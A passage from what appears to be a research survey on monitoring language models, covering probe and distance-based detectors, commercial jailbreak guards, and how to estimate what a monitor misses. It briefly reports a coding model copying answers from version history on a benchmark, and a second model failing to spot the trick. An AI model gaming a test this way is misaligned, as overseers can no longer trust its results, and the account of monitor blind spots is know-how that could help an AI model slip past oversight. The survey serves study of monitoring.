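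McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues propose a similar combination for conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm. Their probes, also trained on labelled examples, caught about 43% of such cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. They suggest using the probes as a first filter in production, but they tested them on existing datasets.

A brief search of research papers and product documentation found no published results from a one-class distance detector monitoring a language model's live traffic. This is weak evidence about what companies use, since they often keep the details of their monitors private.

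The closest examples are commercial tools. Arize's guard, which compares prompts with ten stored jailbreaks, is a behaviour-only detector, but its published catch rate comes from a test dataset. Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)* describes a service that takes a few examples of a new kind of harmful content from a customer and detects similar content. Microsoft says the service matches text using embedding search with a lightweight classifier. This is close to the behaviour-only design, but it is unclear from the description what the classifier is trained on and whether a match depends on distance alone.

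Normal-only detectors appear to be fast enough for live use. Ganguly and colleagues built theirs into vLLM, a program for running language models, where it checked replies every 20 tokens as the model wrote them. In a test with 5,000 prompts, this added less than 6% to the running time.

### Counting what a monitor missed

Records of real use can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to plant, such as the copying on Commit0. They also show how many alarms a monitor raises at real volumes and how much work it takes to review them. But they rarely show how many cases the monitor missed, because reviewers usually read only what it flags.

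If reviewers read a random sample of n unflagged records and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the rate of unwanted records among all the unflagged ones is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean records, the limit is one in 1,000, so a million unflagged records could still contain up to 1,000 unwanted ones. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean records.

Testers can measure a detector's catch rate by planting known attacks in a working system, as in the test of TraceAegis, but only for attacks they thought of.

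Both methods also depend on recognising misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues showed Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 the command that iQuest-Coder-V1 had used to look up an answer in the version history. Claude called the command "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers described the trick.
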